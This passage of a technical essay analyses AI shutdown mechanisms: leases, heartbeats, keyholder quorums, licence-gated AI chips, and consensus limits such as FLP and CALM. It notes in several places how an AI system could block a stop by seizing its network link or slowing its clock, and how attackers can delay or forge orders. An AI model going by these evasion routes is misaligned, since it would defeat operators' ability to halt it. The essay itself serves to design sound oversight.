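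Each loophole has a counterpart for stop orders. A machine that switches itself off when it loses contact would count as failed, so the service would count as available even though nobody could use it. A machine that keeps running would meet the requirement that a wanted stop eventually takes effect, as long as the link eventually recovered. The keyholders' software could avoid false reports by listing a stop as pending until the machine acknowledged it, even though the machine would still be running.

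None of this helps people who need a machine to stop by a particular time. Suppose the workload must halt within an hour of a valid order and must never halt without one. If a partition lasts longer than an hour, the machine can't tell until after the deadline whether an order was issued, so no rule meets both requirements. This version of the argument doesn't require an endless partition or a definition of availability.

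### Running on silence and halting on silence

A designer therefore has to choose which mistake a machine will make when it is cut off.

| Situation | Run on silence | Halt on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outage, no stop wanted | The service continues | The service goes down |
| Keyholders order a stop during an outage | The workload runs until contact returns | The workload halts |
| Someone cuts the link on purpose | That person can block any stop | That person can halt the system at will |

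A 4-of-7 rule may still authorize a stop when three keyholders don't respond, but if the machine keeps running when it loses contact, one person who can cut the right cable can block a stop that all seven have signed. An AI system that gains control of its own network connection can do the same. If the machine instead halts when it loses contact, cutting the cable stops it without any signatures, and the people who rely on the service lose it just as they would after a forged stop.

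The better default depends on how likely it is that a silence conceals a stop order. Call that probability s, and let H and M again be the costs of a false halt and a missed stop. Running on silence costs s × M on average and halting costs (1 − s) × H, so halting is better when

s > H / (H + M).

If a false halt costs $10 million and a missed stop costs $1 billion, the break-even point is 1 in 101, or about 1%. It rises to 50% if a false halt also costs $1 billion. It falls to about 0.01% if a false halt still costs $10 million but a missed stop costs $100 billion.

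The value of s depends on why links fail. Suppose the link fails for an hour every month and keyholders order a stop in one month out of a hundred. If the two are unrelated, the chance that an order falls within a particular outage is about 1 in 73,000, and continuing to run when contact is lost is clearly better at the base-case costs. Now suppose somebody also cuts the link whenever a stop is coming. In a hundred months there would be 100 ordinary outages and one deliberate cut, so s would be 1 in 101, which is the break-even point. The case for halting when contact is lost therefore depends largely on the possibility that somebody, or the AI system itself, would cut the link to prevent a stop.

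An organisation can make different choices for different systems. Gilbert and Lynch note that designers often divide a large system into parts that handle the tradeoff differently. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model could keep running when it loses contact, while an experimental agent in the same data centre halts.

### How a lease works

A machine that halted at the first missed message would halt constantly. A lease sets how long it may continue without hearing from anyone.

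*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea as a way to keep copies of files up to date. In its example, a file server gives a workstation a copy of a program with a 10-second lease. During that time, nobody can change the original without the workstation's approval. If the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. An unreachable machine can therefore delay the change by at most the length of its lease.

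In a stop mechanism, the keyholders, or servers acting for them, renew the machine's permission to run. A typical cycle has five steps:

1. The machine sends a heartbeat, a short signed message with a sequence number, and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The renewing side checks the heartbeat and signs a renewal that quotes the sequence number and grants a fixed duration.
3. The machine checks the renewal and calculates when it expires: the time at which it sent the heartbeat, plus the duration, minus a safety margin.
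4. The machine keeps running and sends more heartbeats well before that time.
5. If the time arrives and no newer renewal has come, the machine halts the workload.

To stop the machine, the keyholders stop renewing.

The machine must count the lease from when it sent the heartbeat, not from when the renewal arrived. If the lease lasts 60 seconds, the margin is 2 seconds and the renewal arrives 30 seconds after the heartbeat was sent, the machine has 28 seconds left. If it counted from arrival, someone who controlled the network could hold back a renewal for a day and then deliver it to give the machine another minute, long after the keyholders thought the lease had ended.

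With this rule, a lease limits how long the machine can run even in a complete partition. Let D be the lease duration and m the margin, and suppose the machine's clock runs slow by at most a fraction ρ. The keyholders sign their last renewal at time t, in answer to a heartbeat that left the machine no later than t. The lease therefore runs for at most D − m after t on the machine's clock, which is at most (D − m)/(1 − ρ) in real time. If m is at least ρD, this is no more than D, so the workload halts by t + D, plus the time the machine needs to check its clock and carry out the halt. For a 60-second lease and a clock that might run 1% slow, a margin of 0.6 seconds is enough.

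No message has to reach the machine after t. Once D has passed, the keyholders can also be sure that the machine has halted, even without confirmation. Gray and Cheriton saw this as the wider use of leases, which let participants draw conclusions from the passage of time when they cannot communicate.

A machine with a lease halts after a fixed period of silence, so it will halt needlessly if a network partition outlasts the lease. Anyone who can cut the network for that long can force a halt. A longer lease makes this harder but also gives an unwanted workload more time to run. A lease can also be too short to use. Gray and Cheriton calculate the useful part of a lease as its full term minus the time the message takes to arrive and an allowance for clock error, so a very short lease may expire before it reaches a distant machine.

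### Clocks, pauses and grace periods

The guarantee depends on the machine's clock. Gray and Cheriton point out that if the leaseholder's clock runs too slowly, the holder may keep using a lease that has expired on the other machines. A fast clock only causes extra renewals or, in a stop mechanism, an early halt. They argue that clock failures are much rarer than crashes or lost messages. That is reasonable for an office workstation, but an AI system that could slow its own clock would have a reason to do so. The workload should therefore be unable to adjust the clock. The clock should also be monotonic, which means that it only moves forward, at a steady rate, even when an administrator resets the date.

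*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes subtler ways for a leaseholder to act after its lease has expired. A program can check that its lease is valid, freeze for several minutes while the computer reclaims unused memory, and then act on that outdated check. Checking again just before acting doesn't solve the problem, because the freeze can come between the check and the action. A message sent before the lease expires can also arrive afterwards. In one incident at the code-sharing site GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

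If the whole machine freezes, the workload does no harm while it is frozen. A freeze is more dangerous if it affects only the enforcement point and the workload keeps running. A designer can reduce that risk by making the workload stop when it no longer receives a regular signal from the enforcement point. The lease limits when the machine halts, but a message sent earlier, such as an order to transfer money, may already be on its way to a bank. Kleppmann's fix for late messages in databases is to attach a number that rises with each new lease and have the recipient reject any request whose number is lower than one it has already seen. For this to work with a stop, the bank would need some way to learn that the old permission had ended.

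A machine can halt without destroying its work in progress. Google's Chubby, a service that helps programs coordinate their access to shared files, renews its leases for 12 seconds at a time by default. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains that a client whose lease runs out without a renewal blocks the application's requests to Chubby and waits through a grace period, normally 45 seconds. If contact returns in that time, the client carries on where it left off. Otherwise, it reports that its session has ended. A stop mechanism could likewise suspend a workload when the lease expires and shut it down only if contact doesn't return during a grace period. Suspending first makes a false halt much less disruptive. But if the workload could keep running during the grace period, that period would only extend the lease.

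### Leases reverse the effect of silence

If stopping a system requires keyholders' signatures, it keeps running when they are silent. The alternative is to let it run on a lease that keyholders must sign to renew, so that their silence stops it. Suppose each renewal needs r of n signatures. If n − r + 1 keyholders are silent, only r − 1 can sign, so the system halts. If r keyholders are corrupted, they can renew the lease indefinitely, even if the others object.

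Under an r-of-n renewal rule, any r keyholders can keep the system running, and any n − r + 1 can halt it by withholding their signatures. The groups that can halt it are the blocking sets of the renewal rule. The two thresholds add up to n + 1, as they did for stop certificates, and are the same as those of a stop rule that requires n − r + 1 signatures. With seven keyholders, if renewal requires four signatures, any four can keep the system running and any four can halt it. If renewal requires six, any six can keep it running and any two can halt it.

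A lease changes which kind of fault causes each failure. An unwarranted halt requires active misuse of several keys under a stop certificate, but only absent keyholders under a lease, and absence is usually far more common. A thief with copies of the keys cannot use them to halt a leased system, since the owners can still sign, but can keep it running with r keys. The next table uses the earlier assumptions that each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable and a 1% chance of having a compromised key.

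| Renewal rule | Silent keyholders that cause a halt | Corrupted keyholders that can keep the system running | Chance that too few are reachable | Chance that a thief can renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 0.019% | 0.000034% |
| 6-of-7 | 2 | 6 | 4.4% | 0.0000000007% |

The fourth column matters more for a lease than for a stop certificate, because a lease needs signatures all the time. Keyholders may have to sign a stop order only once in several years, so a 4.4% chance that too few are available may be tolerable. But if absences usually last longer than the lease, a 6-of-7 renewal rule would halt the system for about 4.4% of the time, or 16 days a year. A 4-of-7 rule would halt it for less than two hours a year.

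People cannot sign renewals every minute, so each keyholder would probably have a server that signs automatically until told not to. This largely solves the problem of absence, but it brings back the problem the lease was meant to solve, because a keyholder's silence again counts in favour of running. The server goes on signing even if the keyholder is asleep, ill or cut off from it. The designer can limit this by requiring keyholders to confirm at intervals, such as once a day, that the server should continue. These confirmations act as a second, slower lease on top of the first.

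A system can also use leases and stop certificates together. While the network works, a certificate halts the workload in seconds, and if the certificate doesn't arrive, the lease expires soon afterwards. Keyholders who sign a stop order must also stop renewing the lease. Otherwise an attacker on the network could discard the certificate and let the renewals through. The combination makes a stop harder to block, but gives outsiders and corrupted keyholders two ways to cause an unwarranted halt.

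### A lease system for AI agents

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a working system of this type. The system supervises AI agents that run simulations and other jobs on clusters, groups of computers that share large calculations. Metere works for Enclawed, which develops the software.

Coordinators, which are programs on separate machines, renew the leases. They keep a shared record of which processes belong to the system and which have a current lease. Each supervised process regularly sends a heartbeat signed by a security device attached to its machine. If the device reports no tampering, the coordinators automatically grant a lease by adding it to the record. These leases cover a loss of contact. A human administrator can also sign an order to evict a process, and its supervisor then kills it.

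Every addition to the record needs the signatures of a quorum of coordinators. With n coordinators, the quorum is

n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For seven coordinators, for example, (7 − 1)/3 is 2, so the quorum is 5. Metere gives the following figures for small groups, with the tolerances restated here as the largest number of faults that the system can withstand.

| Coordinators | Quorum | Corrupted coordinators withstood without conflicting records | Coordinators that can be down without stopping renewals |
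|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The third column follows from the minimum overlap between any two quorums. The last column shows how many missing coordinators are enough to halt the agents. The number is one in a group of two or three, and two in a group of four or five. In a group of seven it is three, which puts this design between the 4-of-7 and 6-of-7 rules above.

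Metere deliberately accepts the loss of renewals, calling it "the safe failure" because every supervised process pauses. That judgement suits a simulation that can resume an hour later better than a service that patients depend on. Ordinary mishaps can also halt small groups. In an early trial, the software promoted a new machine to coordinator before the machine's program was ready. The group then had three coordinators and needed all three signatures, so renewals stopped until the new one started. Metere later changed the software so that a machine must prove it is running before it can become a coordinator.

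Each process applies the expiry rule described earlier, using its own monotonic clock to count from when it sent the heartbeat, so its permission ends before any coordinator could treat it as expired. When a lease is close to expiring, the process sends heartbeats to every coordinator it can reach, so one faulty coordinator cannot cause a halt by ignoring them.

A supervisor program checks the lease every 100 milliseconds. If the lease has expired, the supervisor suspends the process and any others the process has started, then resumes them when a new lease arrives. A program can also request permission from its supervisor before an irreversible step, such as calling an outside service, which lets it stop at a convenient point. If the coordinators lose their quorum, processes pause but keep their membership. The system decides when to evict an absent process by counting additions to the shared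 record rather than hours, so the count does not rise while nothing is being added.

Metere measured the delay with 16 agents, four coordinators and 10-second leases. After two coordinators shut down, all the agents paused within 7.8 to 7.9 seconds. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted. The delay was shorter than 10 seconds because each lease had been running since the agent's last successful heartbeat. The measurement supports the expiry rule, but all the programs ran on one computer, so it does not show how often real network faults would cause needless pauses.

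### Chips that need a licence to run

A supervisor that runs as ordinary software is only as secure as the machine beneath it, so several proposals would put the lease in the AI chip itself. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that manufacturers could install by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software. A regulator signs a licence for one specific chip that allows it a set number of clock cycles, the basic steps in which a chip works. The chip counts down as it runs and, at zero, stops computing until it receives another licence.

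The licences are mainly meant to make smuggled and stolen chips useless, but Petrie notes that regulators could also withhold them more widely if somebody discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system. This would be a slow way to stop the system. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If chips instead needed a message every minute, as Mark Nitzberg suggests, they would stop about 10,000 times sooner.

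A limit on computation also differs from a limit on time. A chip with an unused licence could sit in a warehouse for a year and then run for its full week. Owners could stockpile licences for the same reason. Petrie would discourage this by requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones. In another version, the chip generates a request containing random data, which the regulator must sign. Nobody can prepare the signed answer in advance, so the exchange works as a heartbeat.

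Existing chips may not be able to renew licences often. To prevent an owner from using a licence twice, the chip must permanently record which licences it has used, and Petrie estimates that it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years could accept a new licence only once every 18 days. Licences that allowed more use would save memory, but the chip would run for longer after a renewal was refused.

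Someone who steals a regulator's key can produce licences and keep chips running, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. If there were three regulators and any two could issue a licence, a thief would need two keys to keep every chip running, but every chip could eventually halt if two regulators closed, lost their keys or refused to sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes a central authority, such as a national regulator or treaty body, that would approve or deny renewals. With a single signer, one stolen key is enough to keep the chips running and one long outage is enough to halt them.

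Newer designs aim to make the check harder to remove. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each would block essential operations unless it found a current licence, so an attacker could not bypass the check by disabling a single component. The design uses random numbers to prevent the reuse of old licences, and could require approval from several parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such controls, compares the blocks to a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go. But it describes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical.

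*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would either shut down or run at reduced capacity when their licence expires. Reduced capacity might keep an essential service running through an outage, but it would also let an unwanted workload continue more slowly.

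## When stopping requires agreement

A machine with a lease or a stop certificate can act using only the messages it has received. Some designs require several machines to agree on one outcome, such as all halting or all continuing. Agreement is harder, even on a network that eventually delivers every message.

### The consensus problem

Computer scientists call this problem consensus. Each participant proposes a value, such as "stop" or "continue", and together they must settle on one. The standard definition, as given by Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, includes three main requirements:

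- Agreement: no two correct participants decide differently.
- Validity: a participant may decide only on a value that somebody proposed.
- Termination: every correct participant eventually decides.

A correct participant is one that never fails, and a decision is final. Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property.

Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to achieve. Participants that always decide "continue" satisfy agreement and termination. If each participant adopts its own proposal, they satisfy validity and termination. If nobody ever decides, they satisfy agreement and validity.

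Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol, meaning one without random choices, can guarantee agreement, validity and termination in an asynchronous network if even one participant may crash. This holds even if participants never lie, the network eventually delivers every message exactly once, and termination requires only one participant to decide. In such a network, participants have no synchronized clocks and cannot tell whether a silent participant has crashed or is only slow.

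### Why no protocol always finishes

The proof starts from the assumption that some protocol meets all three requirements. A snapshot of a run records every participant's memory and every undelivered message. The snapshot is open if either outcome could still follow, and settled if only one could, whether or not anyone knows it yet. The argument then has three steps.

The first step shows that at least one starting state is open. Suppose there are three participants. If all propose "continue", validity requires that outcome, and likewise for "stop". We can get from the first case to the second by changing one participant's proposal at a time. If every starting state were settled, the outcome would have to flip at one of these changes. But the participant whose proposal changed might crash before sending anything. The other two would then see the same things before and after the change, so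 they would decide the same way in both cases, which contradicts the flip.

The second step shows that in any open state, a message e waiting for participant p can arrive, perhaps after some other messages, and leave the outcome open. Suppose instead that e always settles the outcome. Since both outcomes are possible, e must lead to "continue" at some moments and to "stop" at others. There must then be two moments, a single step apart, at which e has opposite effects. Say that e leads to "continue" if it arrives before the step and to "stop" if it arrives after.

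- If another participant takes that step, the order makes no difference, because the step and the arrival of e affect different machines. Both orders produce the same state, which cannot be settled in both directions.
- If p takes the step, only p knows which came first. Suppose p goes silent just before both. The others must eventually decide without it, because it may have crashed. But p may only have been slow, and when it resumes, either order is still possible. One order makes "stop" the only possible outcome and the other makes "continue" the only one, although the others have already decided.

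The third step repeats the second forever. The participants take turns, and each receives its oldest waiting message at a moment that leaves the outcome open, so every message arrives but no participant ever decides.

This run can continue forever without any crash, because the possibility of one forces the others to be ready to decide without p. In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues show that consensus is possible if a majority of participants are working and none crashes after the protocol starts. Each participant waits to hear from enough others to form a majority with itself. The participants then compare lists of whom they heard from to identify a single core group, whose proposals determine the result. A participant that is absent from the start is therefore less of a problem than one that goes silent partway through.

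### Why a latch escapes the theorem

Under a plain stop rule, an enforcement point must halt its workload if a valid certificate arrives. Until one does, it can keep the workload running without ever having to conclude that no certificate will come.

This makes the proof fail at the point where p goes silent. Suppose a stop needs three of five signatures and has two, and p has the key that could supply the third. In a consensus protocol, the others would eventually have to decide without p. Under the stop rule, the enforcement points keep the workload running. If p signs an hour later, they halt it, and nobody has to reverse an earlier decision. If p never signs, the workload runs indefinitely only because a signature is missing, and the rule allows this.

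Signatures accumulate, so their order doesn't matter. Two enforcement points that have received different signatures may behave differently for a while, but they can't reach conflicting final states.

The closest published precedent is a Facebook database described by Balakrishnan, Flinn and colleagues (2020) in *Virtual Consensus in Delos*. It records commands in a shared log, a numbered list that every server follows. An operator can seal a log so that it accepts no more entries. The seal is a single bit that can be set but never cleared. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that it doesn't require consensus and that the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. They contrast it with a register that can be written only once but may receive any of several values. Such a register requires a choice between rival proposals, whereas a seal has only one possible proposal.

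In one simple log design, adding an entry requires a server called the sequencer and a majority of the log servers. Sealing the log, which closes it to new entries, requires only a majority of the log servers. The log can therefore still be closed if the sequencer fails and nothing more can be added. This property is also desirable in a stop mechanism.

A latch can still fail if keyholders agree to stop but sign different versions of the order. If four of five keyholders want a stop, and two sign one version while two sign another, neither version has the three signatures it needs. Keyholders can avoid this by using a standard text or by signing every version they agree with, which is harmless because all the versions have the same effect. In a vote between "stop" and "continue", however, a keyholder who signed both could help both reach three signatures.

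### Spreading the certificate

A certificate that reaches one enforcement point still has to reach the rest. In the simplest method, each point forwards the certificate to all the others the first time it arrives, then acts on it. Chandra and Toueg use this method to build reliable broadcast, which ensures that if one correct participant accepts a message, every correct participant eventually does. It works even if all but one of the participants crash. With 40 enforcement points, it takes at most 40 × 39 = 1,560 messages.

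If an enforcement point halts the workload before forwarding the certificate, the other enforcement points may not receive it, because halting can also shut down the software that forwards certificates.

Simple forwarding is not enough for ordinary messages if participants may lie. A dishonest sender could give one value to half the participants and another value to the rest. Gabriel Bracha solved this problem in the 1980s with a protocol that appeared in *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocols* (1987). Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) sets it out for N participants, of whom at most f are corrupted:

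1. The sender sends its value to everyone.
2. Each participant echoes the first value it receives from the sender, and echoes only once.
3. A participant votes for a value after receiving N − f echoes of it, or f + 1 votes for it.
4. A participant accepts a value after receiving N − f votes for it.

The protocol needs N ≥ 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars. With four participants and one liar, a participant votes for a value after receiving three echoes of it. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. Since an honest participant echoes only one value, two different values can't both get three echoes. With only three participants, a participant could wait for at most two echoes, because the liar might stay silent. Two groups of two may share only the liar, who can echo "stop" to one participant and "continue" to another, so the two may vote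 differently.

If one honest participant accepts a value, every honest participant eventually accepts it. The one that accepted has received at least N − f votes, of which at least f + 1 came from honest participants. Those f + 1 votes eventually reach everyone and prompt every honest participant to vote the same way, so they all eventually receive enough votes to accept.

Bracha's protocol works without any time limits. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the protocol allows participants to never accept anything if the sender is faulty. Consensus would require them to decide even then.

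A stop certificate needs less protection than an ordinary message because every recipient can check its signatures. A corrupted enforcement point cannot forge a certificate and has no valid opposite message to send, so it can disrupt delivery only by failing to forward the certificate. Simple forwarding therefore works with any number of corrupted enforcement points, provided that the certificate reaches at least one honest one and the honest ones can eventually contact each other. Bracha's protocol, by comparison, tolerates at most 13 corrupted enforcement points out of 40. However, a corrupted enforcement point can still refuse to halt its own workload.

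### Decisions that later information cannot overturn

The CALM theorem, a more general result, explains why signatures can accumulate without coordination. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes the theorem, whose name is short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program P is monotonic if extra input can only add to its output, so that P(S) is contained in P(T) whenever the input set S is contained in the input set T. According to the theorem, a program can run consistently across many machines without coordination exactly when it is monotonic.

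Hellerstein and Alvaro compare detecting deadlocks with deleting stored objects that nothing refers to any more. A deadlock is a circle of programs, each waiting for the next. Once a machine has found one, no further information can change that finding, so the machine can report it immediately. But a machine that has no record of a reference to an object may not have received that information yet, so it must check with all the other machines before deleting anything.

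An enforcement point can act on "at least three keyholders have signed" as soon as it receives three signatures, so this condition is like the deadlock. "Fewer than three keyholders will sign" is like the unused object, because the enforcement point cannot establish it without confirming that no more signatures will arrive.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) applies the idea to a small election. Three voters each cast one ballot, for a or b, and may not change it. Once two ballots for a have arrived, a has won whatever the third voter does. If the first two ballots are split, the system can safely report that there is no winner yet. To declare that the election has no winner, it must close the polls so that the third ballot cannot count. Hellerstein calls this a commitment, an irrevocable choice that takes coordination to enforce. The same distinction applies between a stop that has too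 few signatures so far and one that has officially failed.

The consistency in the theorem is only a safety property, as Hellerstein notes, so it doesn't guarantee that a result ever arrives. The theorem was proved for asynchronous systems, and *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) reports that some non-monotonic programs don't need coordination when machines work in synchronized rounds.

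Hellerstein and Alvaro say that monotonic programs can have consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. This is compatible with the CAP theorem because CALM defines consistency differently. CAP requires a machine to have the latest value, while CALM only requires it to avoid outputs that it would later have to retract. A machine that keeps running because a partition has delayed a certificate is consistent by CALM's definition but not by CAP's, so CALM doesn't solve the problem of lost contact.

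### Payments without consensus

Digital payments often don't need consensus either, though they seemed to. Bitcoin and many later systems put all transfers in a single order so that nobody can spend the same money twice. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui et al., 2019) showed that a single order is unnecessary if each account has one owner. The owner orders its own payments, and everyone else only checks that the account has enough money. The paper's system uses a form of reliable broadcast instead of consensus.

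"The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency" measures the difficulty of coordinating payments by consensus number, the largest number of participants that can reach consensus using a given kind of shared object and ordinary shared memory. Payments from single-owner accounts have a consensus number of 1, so they can't let even two participants reach consensus. An account with several owners has a consensus number equal to the number of owners.

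Owners of a shared account can use it to agree on one proposal. Suppose three owners share an account containing 6 coins. Each first publishes a proposal. Owner 1 then tries to withdraw 5 coins, owner 2 tries to withdraw 4 and owner 3 tries to withdraw 3. Any two of these withdrawals add up to at least 7 coins, so only one can succeed. The remaining balance is 1, 2 or 3, which matches the number of the owner who succeeded, and everyone adopts that owner's proposal. Any system that always completes such withdrawals can therefore solve consensus among the three.

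The payment system in *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) lets owners of a shared account spend from it simultaneously without consensus, as long as the balance covers all the payments. The owners may need consensus only when the payments would overspend the account.

Ordinary stop orders don't conflict, because halting one site doesn't prevent halting another. But suppose a hospital's AI service runs at two sites, and a rule allows keyholders to halt either site but never both. Two valid certificates, one for each site, would then conflict, like two withdrawals from an account that can cover only one.

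### Stops that do need consensus

The impossibility theorem applies when a stop mechanism has to choose between final outcomes that conflict. Three kinds of design do this.

One case in which stopping requires agreement is a vote that must end in either "stop" or "continue", never both. An organisation might want this if an AI agent has to wait for a verdict before taking a risky step, or if a failed motion to halt cannot be raised again for a month. Suppose there are five keyholders, three matching votes decide the matter, and the first four votes are split evenly while the fifth keyholder is silent. If the system waits for the fifth vote, it may wait forever. If each site closes the vote by its own clock, a late fifth vote may reach one site in time and miss another, so one site records "stop" and the other records "continue". A common closing point would prevent this, but agreeing on one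 is itself a consensus problem.

A second kind of design requires that either all sites halt or none do. This makes sense if a partial shutdown would be worse than a full shutdown or none at all, as when two sites jointly balance a power grid. Reliable broadcast provides a weak form of this guarantee, since every honest site eventually accepts the certificate if one honest site does. Reliable broadcast is not enough if a site can refuse because it cannot halt safely, since one refusal must then keep every site running.

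The same problem arises in databases when several machines must all record a transaction or all discard it. Fischer and colleagues observed that protocols for this task seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or unreachable machine could hold up all the others indefinitely. This observation motivated their theorem, which shows that every asynchronous protocol for the task has such a window.

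For example, suppose one of three sites acts as coordinator. The other two report that they are ready to halt, and then the coordinator stops responding. They must halt if the coordinator has already halted its own workload, but continue if it found that it could not halt safely. They cannot tell which happened, so either choice could break the all-or-none rule.

The problem is harder still if every site must eventually learn either that a stop is coming or that none is. Fauconnier and Guerraoui studied this kind of broadcast, along with consensus, when any number of participants may crash. They found that the weakest realistic failure detector that suffices is a perfect one, which notices every crash and never suspects a working participant. No one can build such a detector in an asynchronous network.

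The third kind of design requires all sites to halt at the same point in a shared log. Suppose several copies of a trading system carry out the same numbered list of orders. If one copy halts after order 1,041 and another after order 1,043, their accounts no longer match. Chandra and Toueg proved that getting participants to accept the same messages in the same order is equivalent to consensus, so a solution to either problem can be used to solve the other.

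Delos seals a log without consensus, so disagreement about where the log ends doesn't delay the stop. Sealing may leave the log's servers with lists of different lengths. The system then finds where the log ends and records that position, together with the log that will replace it, in a separate component that uses consensus. Several machines may try to install a replacement, but only one can succeed. Balakrishnan and colleagues could use a slow, simple consensus protocol because the system needs it only when it changes logs.

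A stop mechanism could follow the same order. Each site would halt as soon as it received a certificate, and the sites would agree afterwards on an official stopping point. Even if that agreement took an hour, the workload would already be halted. The method can repair records, but it can't undo a payment that one copy made after the agreed stopping point. It also doesn't help with an all-or-none rule, because the first site halts without waiting for the others.

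### Ways around the theorem

A designer who does need consensus can weaken one of the theorem's assumptions. The main options are to make assumptions about timing, use a failure detector, or allow random choices.

Protocols for partially synchronous networks always preserve agreement and validity, but they guarantee a decision only once delays become bounded. They also need a majority of participants to keep working, even if the only possible failures are crashes. If participants may lie, the 3f + 1 requirement applies, according to Decentralized Thoughts.

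A failure detector gives each participant a list, which may be wrong, of others it suspects of having crashed. Chandra and Toueg showed that consensus is possible even if the detectors make infinitely many mistakes, provided that a majority of participants are correct and two conditions hold. Each crashed participant must eventually be suspected permanently by some correct one, and at least one correct participant must eventually be free of suspicion.

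Their protocol gives each participant a turn as coordinator:

1. The participants send the coordinator their current preferences, each marked with the round in which it last changed.
2. The coordinator waits for a majority, picks the most recently updated preference and sends it to everyone.
3. Each participant accepts it, or refuses if it suspects that the coordinator has crashed.
4. The coordinator waits for replies from a majority. If they all accept, it announces the decision. Otherwise the next participant takes over.

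Once a majority has accepted a value, no later coordinator can choose a different one, because any majority it hears from includes a member that accepted the first. Falsely suspecting that a coordinator has failed can waste a round, but it cannot produce two conflicting decisions.

Most failure detectors rely on timeouts. A participant suspects a sender it hasn't heard from for a while, and if the sender turns out to be working, the participant waits longer next time. This works if delays eventually stop growing, so a failure detector is largely a convenient way to express an assumption about timing. In a fully asynchronous network, no algorithm can implement a failure detector good enough for consensus.

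Participants can reach agreement without timing assumptions if they make some choices at random. Michael Ben-Or published such a protocol in 1983. Participants exchange their current values in rounds, and each waits for messages from all but f of the others before moving on. A participant adopts a value if it sees strong enough support for it, and otherwise flips a coin to choose its next value. Agreement and validity always hold, and the participants eventually decide with probability 1. An endless run is conceivable but would require an endless series of unlucky flips.

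Ben-Or's protocol needs more than 5f participants, and its expected number of rounds grows exponentially, according to *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience* (Attiya, Flam and Welch, 2025). If five participants each flip a coin, the chance that all five coins match in a given round is 1 in 16. For 40 participants, it is about 1 in 550 billion. Bracha used his reliable broadcast to lower the requirement to more than 3f participants. A later protocol by Ran Canetti and Tal Rabin also finishes in constant expected time, though Attiya and colleagues describe it as an intricate combination of parts. If each round of such a protocol had an even chance of success, about one run in a thousand would still be undecided after 10 rounds, and about one in a million after 20.

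Randomness helps here because the messages do arrive and the coin flips only have to break a tie. It does not help after a loss of contact.

All of these methods need more working participants than some stop rules do. Under a 2-of-7 rule, two keyholders can halt a system even if the other five do not respond. If the same seven people had to reach consensus under partial synchrony, at least four would have to respond, or five if the protocol had to tolerate two dishonest participants. An organisation that chose a low threshold to make stopping easy would lose much of that benefit if it also required consensus to stop.

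### Are endless runs too rare to matter?

Engineers often object that the theorem describes something that almost never happens. The endless run in the proof requires messages to keep arriving in exactly the wrong order forever. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* points out that the probability of such a run can be made arbitrarily small, and that real networks are not always truly asynchronous. Fischer and colleagues also wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". Delos, for example, has consensus at its core and processes over 1.8 billion transactions a day.

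The objection is convincing when delays are accidental, but weaker for a stop order, because someone may be trying to prevent the stop. An attacker who controls part of the network can choose which messages to delay, as the proof does. With a rotating coordinator, the attacker could slow each coordinator in turn until the others suspected it. Chandra and Toueg acknowledge that if every correct participant is repeatedly and falsely suspected, their protocol may never decide, although it will never decide inconsistently. The attacker also needs only a finite delay, such as 61 minutes when a stop must take effect within an hour.

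Randomized protocols address much of this concern. Attiya and colleagues assume an adversary that controls message order and can see every coin flip so far, and some protocols still finish with probability 1 against it. But the adversary only has to deliver messages eventually, so a long enough delay can still make the stop miss its deadline.

If a vote on stopping an AI system stalls, the system may keep running, whereas a stalled database makes its users wait. A designer could prevent this by suspending the AI system whenever a vote is open, but then anyone who could open a vote and delay the result could halt the system without winning the vote.

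## Conflicting stop and restart orders

A halted system usually has to run again, because the alarm was false or because engineers have fixed the fault. A latch cannot change back by itself, so either staff reinstall the workload by hand at every site or keyholders are allowed to sign restart orders. If keyholders can sign both stop and restart orders, two valid certificates can contradict each other.

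### Why the quorums must overlap

Suppose any three of seven keyholders, A to G, can issue either order. A, B and C sign a stop, while D, E and F, who have different information, sign a restart. Both orders are valid, so if each site obeys whichever arrives last, some sites may end up halted and others running, even though every keyholder was honest and every message arrived.

Numbering the orders prevents an attacker from saving an old restart certificate and using it to undo a later stop, if each enforcement point ignores any order with a lower number than the latest one it has obeyed. But numbering doesn't settle every conflict, because A, B and C may number their stop 8 while D, E and F, who haven't heard of it, also number their restart 8.

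The usual remedy is to have honest keyholders sign at most one order per number and to make quorums large enough that any two share an honest member. Contradictory orders with the same number then cannot both be certified, because that member would have to sign both.

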